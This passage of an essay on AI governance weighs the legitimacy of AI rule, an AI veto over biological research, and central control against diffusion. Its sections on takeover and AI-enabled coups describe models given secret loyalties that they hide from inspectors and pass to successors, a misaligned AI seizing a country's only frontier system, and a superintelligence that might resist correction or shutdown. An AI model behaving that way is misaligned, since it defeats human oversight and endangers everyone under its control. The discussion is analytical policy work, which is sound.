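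The Straits Times observed that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, though he did defend one of them, that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons. Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to a contrary view was an old slide that was not in Amodei's words. There is therefore fairly good evidence that some of Anthropic's staff expect or favour a handover, but poor evidence that Amodei wants one.

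Some people in the industry expect AI to take over but don't want it to. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, calls this expectation the "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that it rests on a shared intuition that the outcome is inevitable, not on agreement that it is good. Ball works for a competitor of Anthropic, but other accounts fit his description. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed developer at a large AI company who said that rule by an AI was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. Mowshowitz thinks that most AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

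These are predictions and comparisons of bad outcomes. A person can think life under an AI would be better than extinction, and even vote for it on those grounds, without believing the AI would have any right to rule.

### Where tasks end and government begins

Amodei's distinction is clear for a car or a cancer drug, but less clear in government. A welfare ministry might let an AI decide individual claims, then forecast the budget, then draft the rules. Each is a task, and the minister would still sign the final document. After ten years, though, perhaps nobody at the ministry could tell whether a rule was good.

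In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this can happen to a whole society. As AI replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and the state, it can weaken the ways people control those systems, including voting and consumer choice. This can happen without an AI seizing power or anyone deciding that one should govern. If they are right, a country could reject rule by AI in principle and still approach it through sensible decisions about efficiency.

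### The case for letting an AI rule

A government is legitimate if it has a right to make binding decisions, which is different from having the power to enforce them. The simplest argument for an AI government is that it would make better decisions. On one common view, institutions are legitimate to the extent that they produce just outcomes, and an AI that prevented wars and famines more reliably than any parliament would do well by that standard. Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, regards this as the strongest defence of AI government. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) is also a useful guide to the political theory on both sides.

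An AI might also lack the personal ambitions of human rulers, who may want to win the next election, enrich their relatives or stay out of prison. Many democracies already let unelected experts at an independent central bank set interest rates, because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain. However, an AI's training might give it other motives that nobody intended.

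The philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority holds that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. For example, a pilot landing in fog has good reason to avoid other aircraft, and will do this better by obeying the control tower than by judging the distances alone.

A made-up example shows why the directives have to be binding. Suppose an official has to approve or reject 100 proposals for laboratory work. The official would get 80 right and an AI would get 95 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 23 proposals, and the AI will be right about 19 of those. An official who treats the AI as an adviser and overrules it whenever they disagree will still get 80 right. Unless the official can tell which four disagreements the AI gets wrong, the official will do best by obeying it every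 time, which gets 95 right.

In Rost's reading, Raz's argument only requires people to be able to judge an authority's record for themselves. It does not require them to understand the authority's reasoning. People can judge the record of a control tower, but it is harder to judge an AI that runs an economy, because its decisions change the world so much that nobody can say what would have happened without them. A very capable AI could also predict which statistics people would use to judge it and influence those statistics.

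The service conception also requires authority to be justified separately for each area of decision. Raz accepted that in some matters, such as whom to marry, it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. An AI might earn authority over air traffic and vaccine safety without earning a general right to govern.

### Which objections survive if the AI is wise and kind?

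If an AI really were wiser than any person and wanted what is best for everyone, some well-known objections to its rule would fail. The political scientist Robert Dahl was the main modern critic of "guardianship", Plato's idea that people with superior knowledge should rule. Rost reports two of his arguments: that hardly anyone could have the knowledge and virtue needed to rule, and that no identifiable group has ever shown that it has them. Both arguments are about human limitations that this AI would not have. The political theorist Hélène Landemore's argument that a varied group of people thinks better than any single expert may also fail, because it compares people only with other people.

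Dahl's word "identifiable" still matters outside the example, where somebody would have to find out whether an AI is wise and benevolent, not just stipulate it, before handing over power. Nobody can yet read an AI's goals reliably, so Dahl's arguments remain good reasons not to install any particular AI today, even if they don't show that rule by a perfect one would be wrong.

David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, grants that experts may know best, but denies that this gives them the right to give orders. He calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but still has no right to force it on a competent adult who refuses. This objection applies however wise the AI is. But it shows only that supporters of AI rule need another premise, such as the need to protect other people's lives. Many people think that need allows the state to quarantine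 someone with a dangerous infectious disease on expert advice.

A vote might give an AI the right to rule, but only if people had a real choice. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* criticizes AI companies for offering the public a say over details while deciding for themselves whether to build the technology at all. A majority would also need to be able to remove the AI later. Otherwise, the next generation would be ruled by an AI it had never consented to.

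Philip Pettit's objection concerns that power to remove a ruler. He defines freedom as "non-domination", meaning that nobody has an unchecked capacity to interfere in your life, whether or not they use it. His standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. The slave is still not free, because he depends on the master's goodwill. Making the AI kinder therefore does not answer the objection. One reply is that if the AI is certain to stay kind, people need not fear a change of mood as the slave does, and it is unclear what else they lose. Pettit's followers would say that they lose their standing as equals, who can insist on good treatment rather than hope for it. People who care mainly about welfare tend to find this unconvincing, and better evidence about AI will not settle the disagreement.

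By Pettit's standard, the mere existence of an AI able to overpower everyone is a problem, because it could interfere with people whether or not anyone had given it an official role. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, reaches a similar conclusion on practical grounds and proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the company's reason is that people might be unable to control a system they cannot understand, even if it were perfectly aligned.

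The last objection draws on John Rawls and other philosophers, who hold that political power is legitimate only if it can be justified to citizens by "public reason", meaning reasons that all reasonable people could understand and accept. Whether a wise AI can meet this test depends on why people can't follow its reasoning. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, but could not let it determine a sentence. The program's maker kept its method secret. Rost calls this kind of problem "opacity", and better tools or disclosure could solve it. He reserves "incomprehensibility" for reasoning that no human could follow even with full access to it.

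Rost overstates his case when he expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible. He reasons that an AI that used only arguments people can follow would lose its supposed advantage, but some answers are hard to find and easy to check, such as the solution to a sudoku or a timetable with no clashes. An AI could propose a peace treaty that all diplomats could understand, even though none had thought of it. His point is more persuasive for decisions that depend on long-range forecasts, such as suppressing a technology now because of what it would lead to in 40 years. The AI could state its conclusion plainly, but citizens would have to trust the forecast.

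### Rost's six tests

Rost applies these theories to an arrangement in which a superintelligence holds authority over a limited field, such as monitoring threats to human survival. Elected governments keep all other powers, can override the AI or dissolve its role, and must renew that role periodically. He assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job. Even on these generous terms, he finds the arrangement fails four of six tests.

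| Test | What it asks | Rost's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control it in practice? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, but better design might repair it |
| Resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might repair it |
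| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |

The last two results are not passes, because nobody knows how to guarantee that a superintelligence would explain itself honestly or accept being shut down. Rost thinks research might solve those problems without changing the basic arrangement. Better institutions might repair the failures of subsidiarity and resilience. For example, an independent court could enforce the limits on the AI's powers, and several AIs could check one another so that a single breakdown would not be fatal.

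He argues that the checks on an ordinary institution work because they are partly independent, so a weakness in one does not weaken the others. A central bank may publish obscure minutes, but it still has to answer questions from legislators, who have economists of their own, and politicians can replace its governor. With a superintelligence, all of these checks depend on whether the overseers can tell if it is doing well. If they can't, they won't understand its explanations, ask it the right questions or know when to replace it.

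Suppose three independent checks each miss one abuse in five. All three will miss the same abuse less than 1% of the time. But if all three rely on the same people to understand the AI, and those people fail to understand one case in five, they will all miss an abuse 20% of the time. A fourth check that relies on the same people would not help.

This is the most valuable part of Rost's analysis, but it weakens his main result. If legitimacy and non-domination both fail because people cannot evaluate the AI, counting them as separate failures overstates the case. His "four out of six" is better read as one deep problem and two problems of institutional design.

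Rost's scoring rule is also too strict. Failing any one test is enough to make a proposal inadequate, yet he admits that existing institutions do not satisfy all six perfectly. In his own examples, critics find that the European Commission still dominates to some degree despite its many checks, and financial regulators remained weak after the 2008 crisis. By that rule, much of modern government would also be inadequate. A fairer method would compare an AI with the human institution it would replace and ask how badly each fails. The AI might still do worse, but failing a single test would no longer be enough to rule it out.

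Rost considers the charge that he rigged the result by taking his tests from democratic theory and applying them to something he defines as beyond human understanding. He replies that human institutions get mixed results on the tests, so it is possible to pass them. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could pass. His better reply is to state the democratic commitments openly and ask, for each failure, whether the fault lies with the AI or with a theory developed when no one had to consider such a ruler. Someone who judges governments purely by results can reject the public reason test, but would then need a way to measure those results without relying on the AI.

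### An AI that can only say no

A power much smaller than an AI Nanny's is easier to judge. Suppose a treaty gives an AI a veto over dangerous biological research. The AI could forbid an experiment but do nothing else, such as order research, spend money or arrest anyone. It also could not attach conditions to an approval, because that would let it steer the whole field through the conditions it set. Even this veto does not fit Amodei's distinction, because the AI would be performing a task when it screened proposals and governing when it issued refusals that scientists had to obey.

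The countries in the treaty would have to set the AI's scope. They could list particular germs and techniques, which would set clear limits but soon go out of date, or write a general standard, such as "likely to enable mass killing", which would stay current but leave the AI to interpret its own powers. Rost describes three ways such powers grow, and all three could happen here. Governments impressed by the AI's work might vote to add chemistry. In a pandemic, the AI might block something outside its field, and everyone might approve afterwards. Or it might be unclear from the start whether, for instance, a computer program that designs proteins counts as biological research.

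He suggests a different remedy for each: a mandate that is hard to amend, emergency rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes about the boundary. The last looks the most workable, because judges who couldn't tell whether an experiment is dangerous could still decide whether the treaty covers it.

A scientist whose experiment the AI had blocked should be able to appeal, presumably to a panel of human biologists. But a full explanation of why an experiment is dangerous may tell people how to make a weapon. The panel would have to meet in secret, so the public could not examine the reasons for the block even if every biologist on the panel understood them. The panel may also be less accurate than the AI, as in the example of the 100 proposals. If it then overrules the AI at every disagreement, the AI adds nothing, and if it never overrules the AI, the appeal is a formality.

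The treaty could instead make a veto expire after 90 days unless the panel confirms it. Some dangerous experiments would then go ahead because the panel wrongly let a veto lapse. But people would make the final decision, and the AI could only delay experiments. That is no longer rule by AI, which is the main reason this version is much easier to defend.

Vetoes also make the AI's record hard to judge, which matters for anyone who relies on Raz. A forbidden experiment never takes place, so nobody learns whether it would have caused a disaster or led to a cure. An AI that vetoed every experiment would have a perfect safety record. The panel could test the AI with old proposals whose results are known but unpublished, or re-examine a random sample of its vetoes, though a very capable AI might recognise the tests. Rost suggests confining AI authority to fields where people can judge it by outcomes.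 Preventing catastrophes, where supporters of control most want help, fits that condition poorly because successful prevention leaves little evidence.

The member states should also be able to switch the AI off, and the simplest rule is that its authority lapses every few years unless they vote to renew it. How well this rule works depends on who carries out the vetoes. If laboratories and the companies that make DNA obey the AI because the law requires it, the members can end its power by changing the law. If the AI itself controls the machines that make DNA, the members may need its cooperation. Rost sees three obvious ways to get that cooperation from a superintelligence. It might want to accept correction, which assumes that alignment has succeeded. Its restraints might hold however clever it is, which nobody has demonstrated. Or it might be too weak to resist, but then it is not the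 superior mind that the argument requires. He leaves open the possibility that it would accept correction after deciding for itself that people's trust was worth having.

The third way may be good enough for a job this narrow. An AI that was excellent at spotting dangerous biology but ordinary at everything else could do better than a human committee without being able to outwit a government.

The treaty also has to say what happens to research while the AI is off. If all experiments could go ahead, terrorists would have a reason to sabotage the AI. But if all experiments had to stop, a fault in the AI would halt work on vaccines as well as weapons, and governments would hesitate to switch it off even when they distrusted it. Human reviewers could take over, but only if they had stayed in practice. So the member states would have to keep paying people to review the same proposals as the AI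 for years, even though the AI did it better.

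## Is central control more dangerous than letting AI spread?

An AI that can only delay an experiment for 90 days can't do much harm even if something goes wrong with it. Most proposals for central control would give an authority, usually a human one, far more power than that. Step 5 of the argument for control works only if this authority is less dangerous than the many holders of AI it replaces, so a fair comparison has to include what the authority might do with its power.

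### How a few people could use AI to seize a country

Dictators have always needed other people's help, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, the research group Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this check, because a leader whose robots and software could do the work of soldiers and officials would need hardly any human supporters.

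This would require AI systems that obey one person, and Forethought thinks they could come about without anyone planning a coup. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and can plausibly ask that military robots follow the commander's orders. If war seems close, the armed forces may deploy the robots before anyone has decided how the robots should respond to an illegal order from the head of state.

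A developer could also give an AI a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company might replace most of the research staff with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help design its successor and pass the loyalty on. Years later, the army might buy robots that run on one of its descendants, which would try to hide its loyalty from the army's inspectors. At present, secret loyalties are crude and easy to find, and adding one takes so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Forethought expects both obstacles to shrink as AI takes over AI research.

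Even without robots in the army, a small group could gain a great advantage by keeping the best AI to itself. Companies already use new models internally for months before they release them. If AI starts to speed up research, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability. The group could use its AI to design weapons without employing anyone who might warn the public, or to break into the military's systems. It wouldn't have to capture the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could stop other forces from intervening.

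Centralisation makes all of this easier. If a country has only one advanced AI project, nobody outside it has AI good enough to examine its models properly, and the armed forces have no other supplier. But a coup is also possible in a country with several leading companies. All of Forethought's scenarios depend on AI far more capable than today's. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single national project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and supporters of control think governments do need one for that reason.

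### One point of failure

Central control could make theft of a dangerous model less likely, so the common criticism that a central project would be a single point of failure is partly misleading about theft. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing the model to thieves in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 5% with one holder and about 40% with ten independent holders. The central project might also afford better guards.

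A theft or an accident could be more dangerous under central control. If several groups have similar models and one is stolen, the others can use theirs to defend against it, but if the central project had the only model of its kind, nobody else would have anything comparable. A flaw also does more damage when everyone depends on the same system. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread so widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

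A misaligned AI would be worse in a central project for the same reason. It could gain control of the only frontier system in the country, and perhaps the police and the army as well. One commenter on the Forethought report noted that human coups and AI takeovers are linked. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with weapons while removing the people who might have restrained it, so even a successful coup could end with the AI taking over the country.

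### How long could a tyranny last?

Tyrannies have usually ended because the ruler died, the people or the army turned on him, or another country defeated or outperformed his. AI could help a ruler stay in power by replacing the people who might rebel, and Forethought thinks he could leave AI systems to pursue his goals long after his death. The result could be "lock-in", a political order so entrenched that later generations can't change it. Lock-in would be dangerous even under a well-meaning government. If the leading powers of 1750 had been able to fix their laws for ever, most would have made slavery permanent.

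In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime can survive for a very long time only if each leader's successors remain believers, an idea he had summarised in a post on Econlib (2005). But while freer countries exist, future leaders will see that people live better elsewhere. The regime could shut out the rest of the world, but then it would fall dangerously far behind its rivals. The Soviet Union and China both changed course within a few years of losing Stalin and Mao, under men who had risen through the system.

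A world government would have no rivals, so it could cut its future leaders off from outside ideas without falling behind anyone. Caplan therefore sees movement towards world government as the main political danger. He sees the main technological danger in anything that solves the problem of succession, which an AI that never ages and keeps its goals would do completely.

In another post, on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will appear within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He warned that people who want a world government to prevent global catastrophes could help bring about something worse. His chapter puts the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and 25% if only one is left. These are openly guesses, but they show how much of his fear comes from the loss of rival countries.

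The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* raises the same worry as Bostrom, that nobody could escape a bad world government by moving abroad. It adds that such a government would worsen voters' ignorance of politics, already a problem for national democracies.

North Korea is a problem for Caplan's argument. The Kim family has passed down power twice, next door to a much richer and freer South Korea, so a regime can seal itself off for decades without ruling the world. Isolation has made the country poor, and the regime has relied heavily on China, but it has survived. Rivalry between states also causes arms races and wars, while Caplan's argument counts only its benefit to freedom. The sociologist James Hughes made roughly this reply in a talk about catastrophic risks, *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (2008). He accepts that government has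 risks, but answers that "there are also risks of anarchy".

### What Washington did to Anthropic

Coups and world governments are speculative, but the American government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is some evidence of how officials use wide powers over an AI company.

Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for anything lawful, but the company refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Four days later Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products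 and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work.

The government argues that a military can't depend on a supplier that decides which orders its product will follow. It claimed in court in May that Anthropic might cut off its product at any time because of the company's "ideological" views, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. This argument has some democratic force, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. Anyone who worries about the power of AI companies should hesitate before letting one of them set military policy.

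Anthropic says the government punished it for refusing a demand. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, largely agreed. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she ruled that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, and wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She noted that the Pentagon kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it really feared sabotage.

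A month later a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. It found no sign of retaliation, because the Pentagon had done business with Anthropic for years while the company publicly campaigned for AI safety, and fell out with it only over the contract. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that this reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike. The National Law Review points out that the same reading might even cover a software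 company that cuts off customers who don't pay.

In October, 17 former national security officials who had served under both parties asked the full court to reconsider. They noted that the Pentagon had announced its decision before completing the legally required review, and wrote that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they also warned that no company can promise to build AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may get it blacklisted. Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* reported that on 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, Morse's (2026) *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.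 Is Anthropic's Case Next?* predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Separately, export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline in June. Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic but also builds its own models, told the Treasury secretary that it knew a way around Fable's safeguards that exposed the model's hacking abilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. Officials could argue that they had to act fast because anyone who learned the trick could start using it within hours. Axios also reported that Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. The models came back online after nearly three weeks. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, called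 the government's approach "very ad hoc".

Both episodes show that officials will use whatever powers they have, quickly and without much explanation. But the June shutdown also used the sort of emergency power to stop a system that supporters of control want. The blacklisting is more worrying, because the government used its power against a company that had refused to help with mass surveillance. The government asked only for lawful uses and may simply have objected to a supplier's veto, so the blacklisting doesn't show that it was planning such surveillance. Anthropic could also sue, and it lost only one customer. If the company had needed a government licence to train or sell any model, the same officials could have threatened it with closure. The courts would have been its main protection, and Judge Lin's ruling came six months after the announcement.

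### The case for openness

The June shutdown influenced the debate about openness. On 24 July Jensen Huang of Nvidia used his first post on X to promote Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It appeared four days after reports that the administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted. The programmer Simon Willison thought it reasonable to worry about such a ban after what had happened to Fable. His *Open letters about AI development* (2026) says that Microsoft organised the letter and that 235 companies, including OpenAI, had signed by early August.

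The signatories concede that nobody can control a model's weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But thieves can steal closed models, customers can misuse them, and the models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a few closed models run everything, each becomes a single point of failure. With open weights, many researchers can look for faults, and defenders can have AI as good as the attackers'.

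They compare this to open-source software, which has often become more secure because anyone can inspect and repair it. The comparison works for faults that a model's users want to fix, but not for dangerous abilities, because a person who wants help with a weapon will keep the old version and ignore the repaired one. Huang also acknowledges a commercial interest, telling Fortune that more use of AI means Nvidia will "sell a lot more" computers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That is a reason to check his argument carefully, though it isn't evidence that he is wrong.

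In August, Mark Zuckerberg published a longer defence of wide access, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Zuckerberg's essay came out days after one of Meta's own models hacked another company. Zuckerberg argues that no single superintelligence could be good for everybody, because people want incompatible things. He wants safety to come from a balance of power, as in a democracy. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he thinks a single owner of superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, while wide ownership would let everyone secure their systems.

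The lawyer example is persuasive because a trial gives both sides a turn to speak and a judge to decide, but an attacker who releases a virus doesn't wait for the other side. Zuckerberg answers that the police and the army will have far more computing power than criminals, and so will get more intelligence from the same models. That advantage should help them catch hackers, but it won't necessarily produce a vaccine in time.

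He also admits that an AI able to improve itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same hardware. It could then become the single superintelligence he fears, stronger than everyone else combined. He hopes that several companies will reach this stage at about the same time and keep most of their computing power working for ordinary people. Neither outcome is certain, and a company that held back might lose the race.

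Giving many people access to AI doesn't give them control over it. If three billion people use assistants that run in Meta's data centres, Meta can still change or switch off every assistant. Zuckerberg offers a private mode that even Meta can't look into, and says an independent board will approve the safety rules for releasing models. He also promises to publish the weights of some models again. Only published weights would give people AI that Meta couldn't take away, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are published.

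### Building defences instead

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed another way to protect people without a central guardian. In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he argued for "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make attack harder, such as secure software, clean indoor air, early detection of epidemics and tools for checking facts. He pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains have made it hard to conquer and have helped it stay decentralised. If good defences make other places similarly hard to attack, people will have less need of a powerful protector.

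Buterin's defensive acceleration overlaps with Bostrom's differential development, but Buterin worries much more about who would be in charge. In a series of Twitter polls, he asked his followers whether they would prefer a ten-year delay to advanced AI or a monopoly on it held by a particular group, such as a company, a government or an international body. Most chose the delay in every poll. His followers are not a representative sample, but the results show that people can fear both AI and those who would control it.

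Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case for resilience. They argue that limits on who may have AI are brittle. A leak or a cheaper training method could undo them at once, and a society that had relied on them would have neglected its other defences. Like Helen Toner, they expect such limits to need ever harsher enforcement.

Their follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, describes how this has worked with software. For years, programmers have had free tools that find security holes far faster than any person can. Attackers could use them too, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such changes have been painful. When computer worms were new, for example, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to endanger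 schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, and want governments to pay experts to test the security of these targets before criminals do.

They also explain why governments neglect this work. A president may need only one order to restrict an AI company, but protecting thousands of hospitals requires money from Congress, cooperation among several agencies, and work by each hospital. Three years after Buterin's essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. So the usual complaint that central control needs an unrealistically competent government also applies to resilience.

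Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to change slowly, giving society time to adapt. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this. Its forecasters expect advanced AI to spread quickly once it exists. If they are right, a ten-year programme to secure hospitals would finish much too late. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adapt.

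### Software and disease

To see how resilience might work for software, suppose security researchers use AI to find a critical flaw in a program that ten million websites run, and the program's developers release a fix a few days later. If 95% of the websites install it within a week, half a million will still be open to attack. Criminals can also study the fix to learn where the flaw is, as in Epoch AI's Firefox test.

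Supporters of resilience could fairly count this as a success, because most of the websites would be safe without anyone restricting AI. But that depends on the researchers finding the flaw first, since a criminal with the same AI might find it and tell nobody.

The researchers might not need open weights, since they could use a closed model. But Zuckerberg points out that companies relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities after incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. And under strict licensing, independent researchers might not have access to any model good enough. A sensible middle position would be to give defenders early access to the strongest closed models, as several companies already do. Someone would have to decide who counts as a defender, though, and the owner of a small website probably wouldn't qualify.

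Biology is harder because a defence takes much longer to reach people. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19, and Moderna designed a vaccine within days. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine almost 11 months after the sequence came out. Most of that time went on clinical trials and manufacturing, which AI can't shorten nearly as easily as design. The omicron variant spread through the United States and Europe in about 100 days. A pathogen that spread as fast and killed a large share of those it infected would do most of its damage before a vaccine arrived on the 2020 schedule.

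Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also has slow physical work to do. Someone who knows how to make a pathogen still needs the materials, the equipment and the practical skill to use them. Governments can intervene there by checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Zuckerberg likewise expects physical materials to be easier to control than knowledge. He adds that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, though he admits there is little history to judge by.

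These are good proposals, but they are a form of control. A DNA company that has to screen its customers is a licensed gatekeeper, just as an AI company would be under stricter rules. But DNA screening interferes with far fewer people than limits on general-purpose AI would. It may fail if desktop machines for making DNA become common. Defences that work against any airborne germ, such as filters and stockpiled masks, don't have this weakness and can be in place before an attack. They cost money every year, though, and governments tend to lose interest when there is no epidemic.

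Resilience therefore looks better for software than for disease. One can reasonably favour wide access to models that are good at finding software flaws and still want tight control over models that could help someone make a pathogen. This is awkward in practice, because the same general-purpose model may be able to do both, and users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

### Can a central authority be made less dangerous?

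Supporters of central control can argue for an authority whose powers are divided. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, that no single person be able to command enough military AI for a coup, and that a project share its most powerful AI with several independent groups. A legislature with AI as good as the president's would have a better chance of noticing a plot. But each additional group with access could leak the AI, so sharing it gives up part of the benefit of having few holders.

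In 2025 Buterin suggested a way to divide authority over AI chips in a global emergency. Chip makers would build in a lock, and the chips would keep running only if three international bodies approved every week. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so no government could switch off its rivals' machines and keep its own running. The lock could cut the world's computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. The idea is attractive because the bodies could stop everyone but couldn't gain an advantage for themselves. It depends on chip makers everywhere building in the lock and on nobody finding a way around it.

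Time limits are another common proposal, and their record with human governments is mixed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers and set 16 of them to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 permanent. The other two lapsed in 2020, about 14 years later than planned. An expiry date is useful because it forces legislators to vote again, but they may vote to extend the powers. It gives no protection against someone who has already used the authority's AI to take over.

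Outside auditors could make abuses harder to hide. Helen Toner told Axios that neither industry nor government should have full control, and suggested combining a technically capable agency with independent audits and legal liability. She would rather have each company's best models assessed every few months than just before release, when there is heavy pressure to finish quickly. Regular checks would also cover models that a company never releases, which matter most in Forethought's scenarios. But auditors usually have less advanced AI than the company they are checking, so they might miss a well-designed secret loyalty.

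Finally, a central project could share its benefits. If other countries were guaranteed medicines, cheap computing and part of the profits, they would have less reason to start dangerous projects of their own. Such guarantees would make countries more willing to join but do little to protect them later, since a project that no longer needed their cooperation could stop sharing. They would be safer with something the project couldn't take back, such as their own chips and copies of its models, but they could also use these to build dangerous systems.

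Forethought is still fairly optimistic, because no leader today can be sure who would hold power after a coup, so even powerful people have a reason to agree on protections now. A president might later remove some of these protections, but others would be harder to remove, such as limits that a supplier has built into the AI it sells. The Pentagon objected to this kind of limit in its dispute with Anthropic. The dispute matters to anyone who wants central control with safeguards, because it shows that a government may treat a safeguard against itself as a security risk.

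### Comparing the two risks

A made-up calculation shows what the choice between central control and diffusion depends on. Suppose letting AI spread carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Central control cuts that risk to 2% but adds a 20% risk of lasting tyranny, which we judge half as bad as the catastrophe. For simplicity, we assume that catastrophe and tyranny can't both happen.

Diffusion then scores 10% and control scores 12% (2% plus half of 20%), so control is worse. If the risk of tyranny is 10% instead of 20%, control scores 7% (2% plus half of 10%) and is better. With these numbers, the two options are equal at a 16% risk of tyranny.

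If the risk of catastrophe is *d* under diffusion and *c* under control, and tyranny is *w* times as bad as catastrophe, control is better when the risk of tyranny is below (*d* − *c*) / *w*. The table keeps *c* at 2% and varies *d* and *w*.

| Risk of catastrophe under diffusion | How bad tyranny is, compared with catastrophe | Control is better if the risk of tyranny is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
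| 10% | A quarter as bad | 32% |
| 10% | Half as bad | 16% |
| 10% | Equally bad | 8% |
| 20% | Half as bad | 36% |
| 5% | Half as bad | 6% |

Better defences would move us towards the bottom row. If they halved the danger of diffusion to 5%, central control would be worth having only if it carried a much lower risk of tyranny. Divided powers and audits strengthen the case for control by making tyranny less likely.

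The example also leaves out two possibilities that could change the answer. The first is that AI spreads despite attempts to control it. If there is an even chance of that, and the risk of catastrophe if AI spreads is still 10%, the average risk of catastrophe under control is 6%. Control is then the better option only if its risk of tyranny is below 8%, down from 16%. The second is that a company or a president could still stage a coup in a world with several AI developers. If that risk is 5%, diffusion scores 12.5%, which is slightly worse than control even with a 20% risk of tyranny under control.

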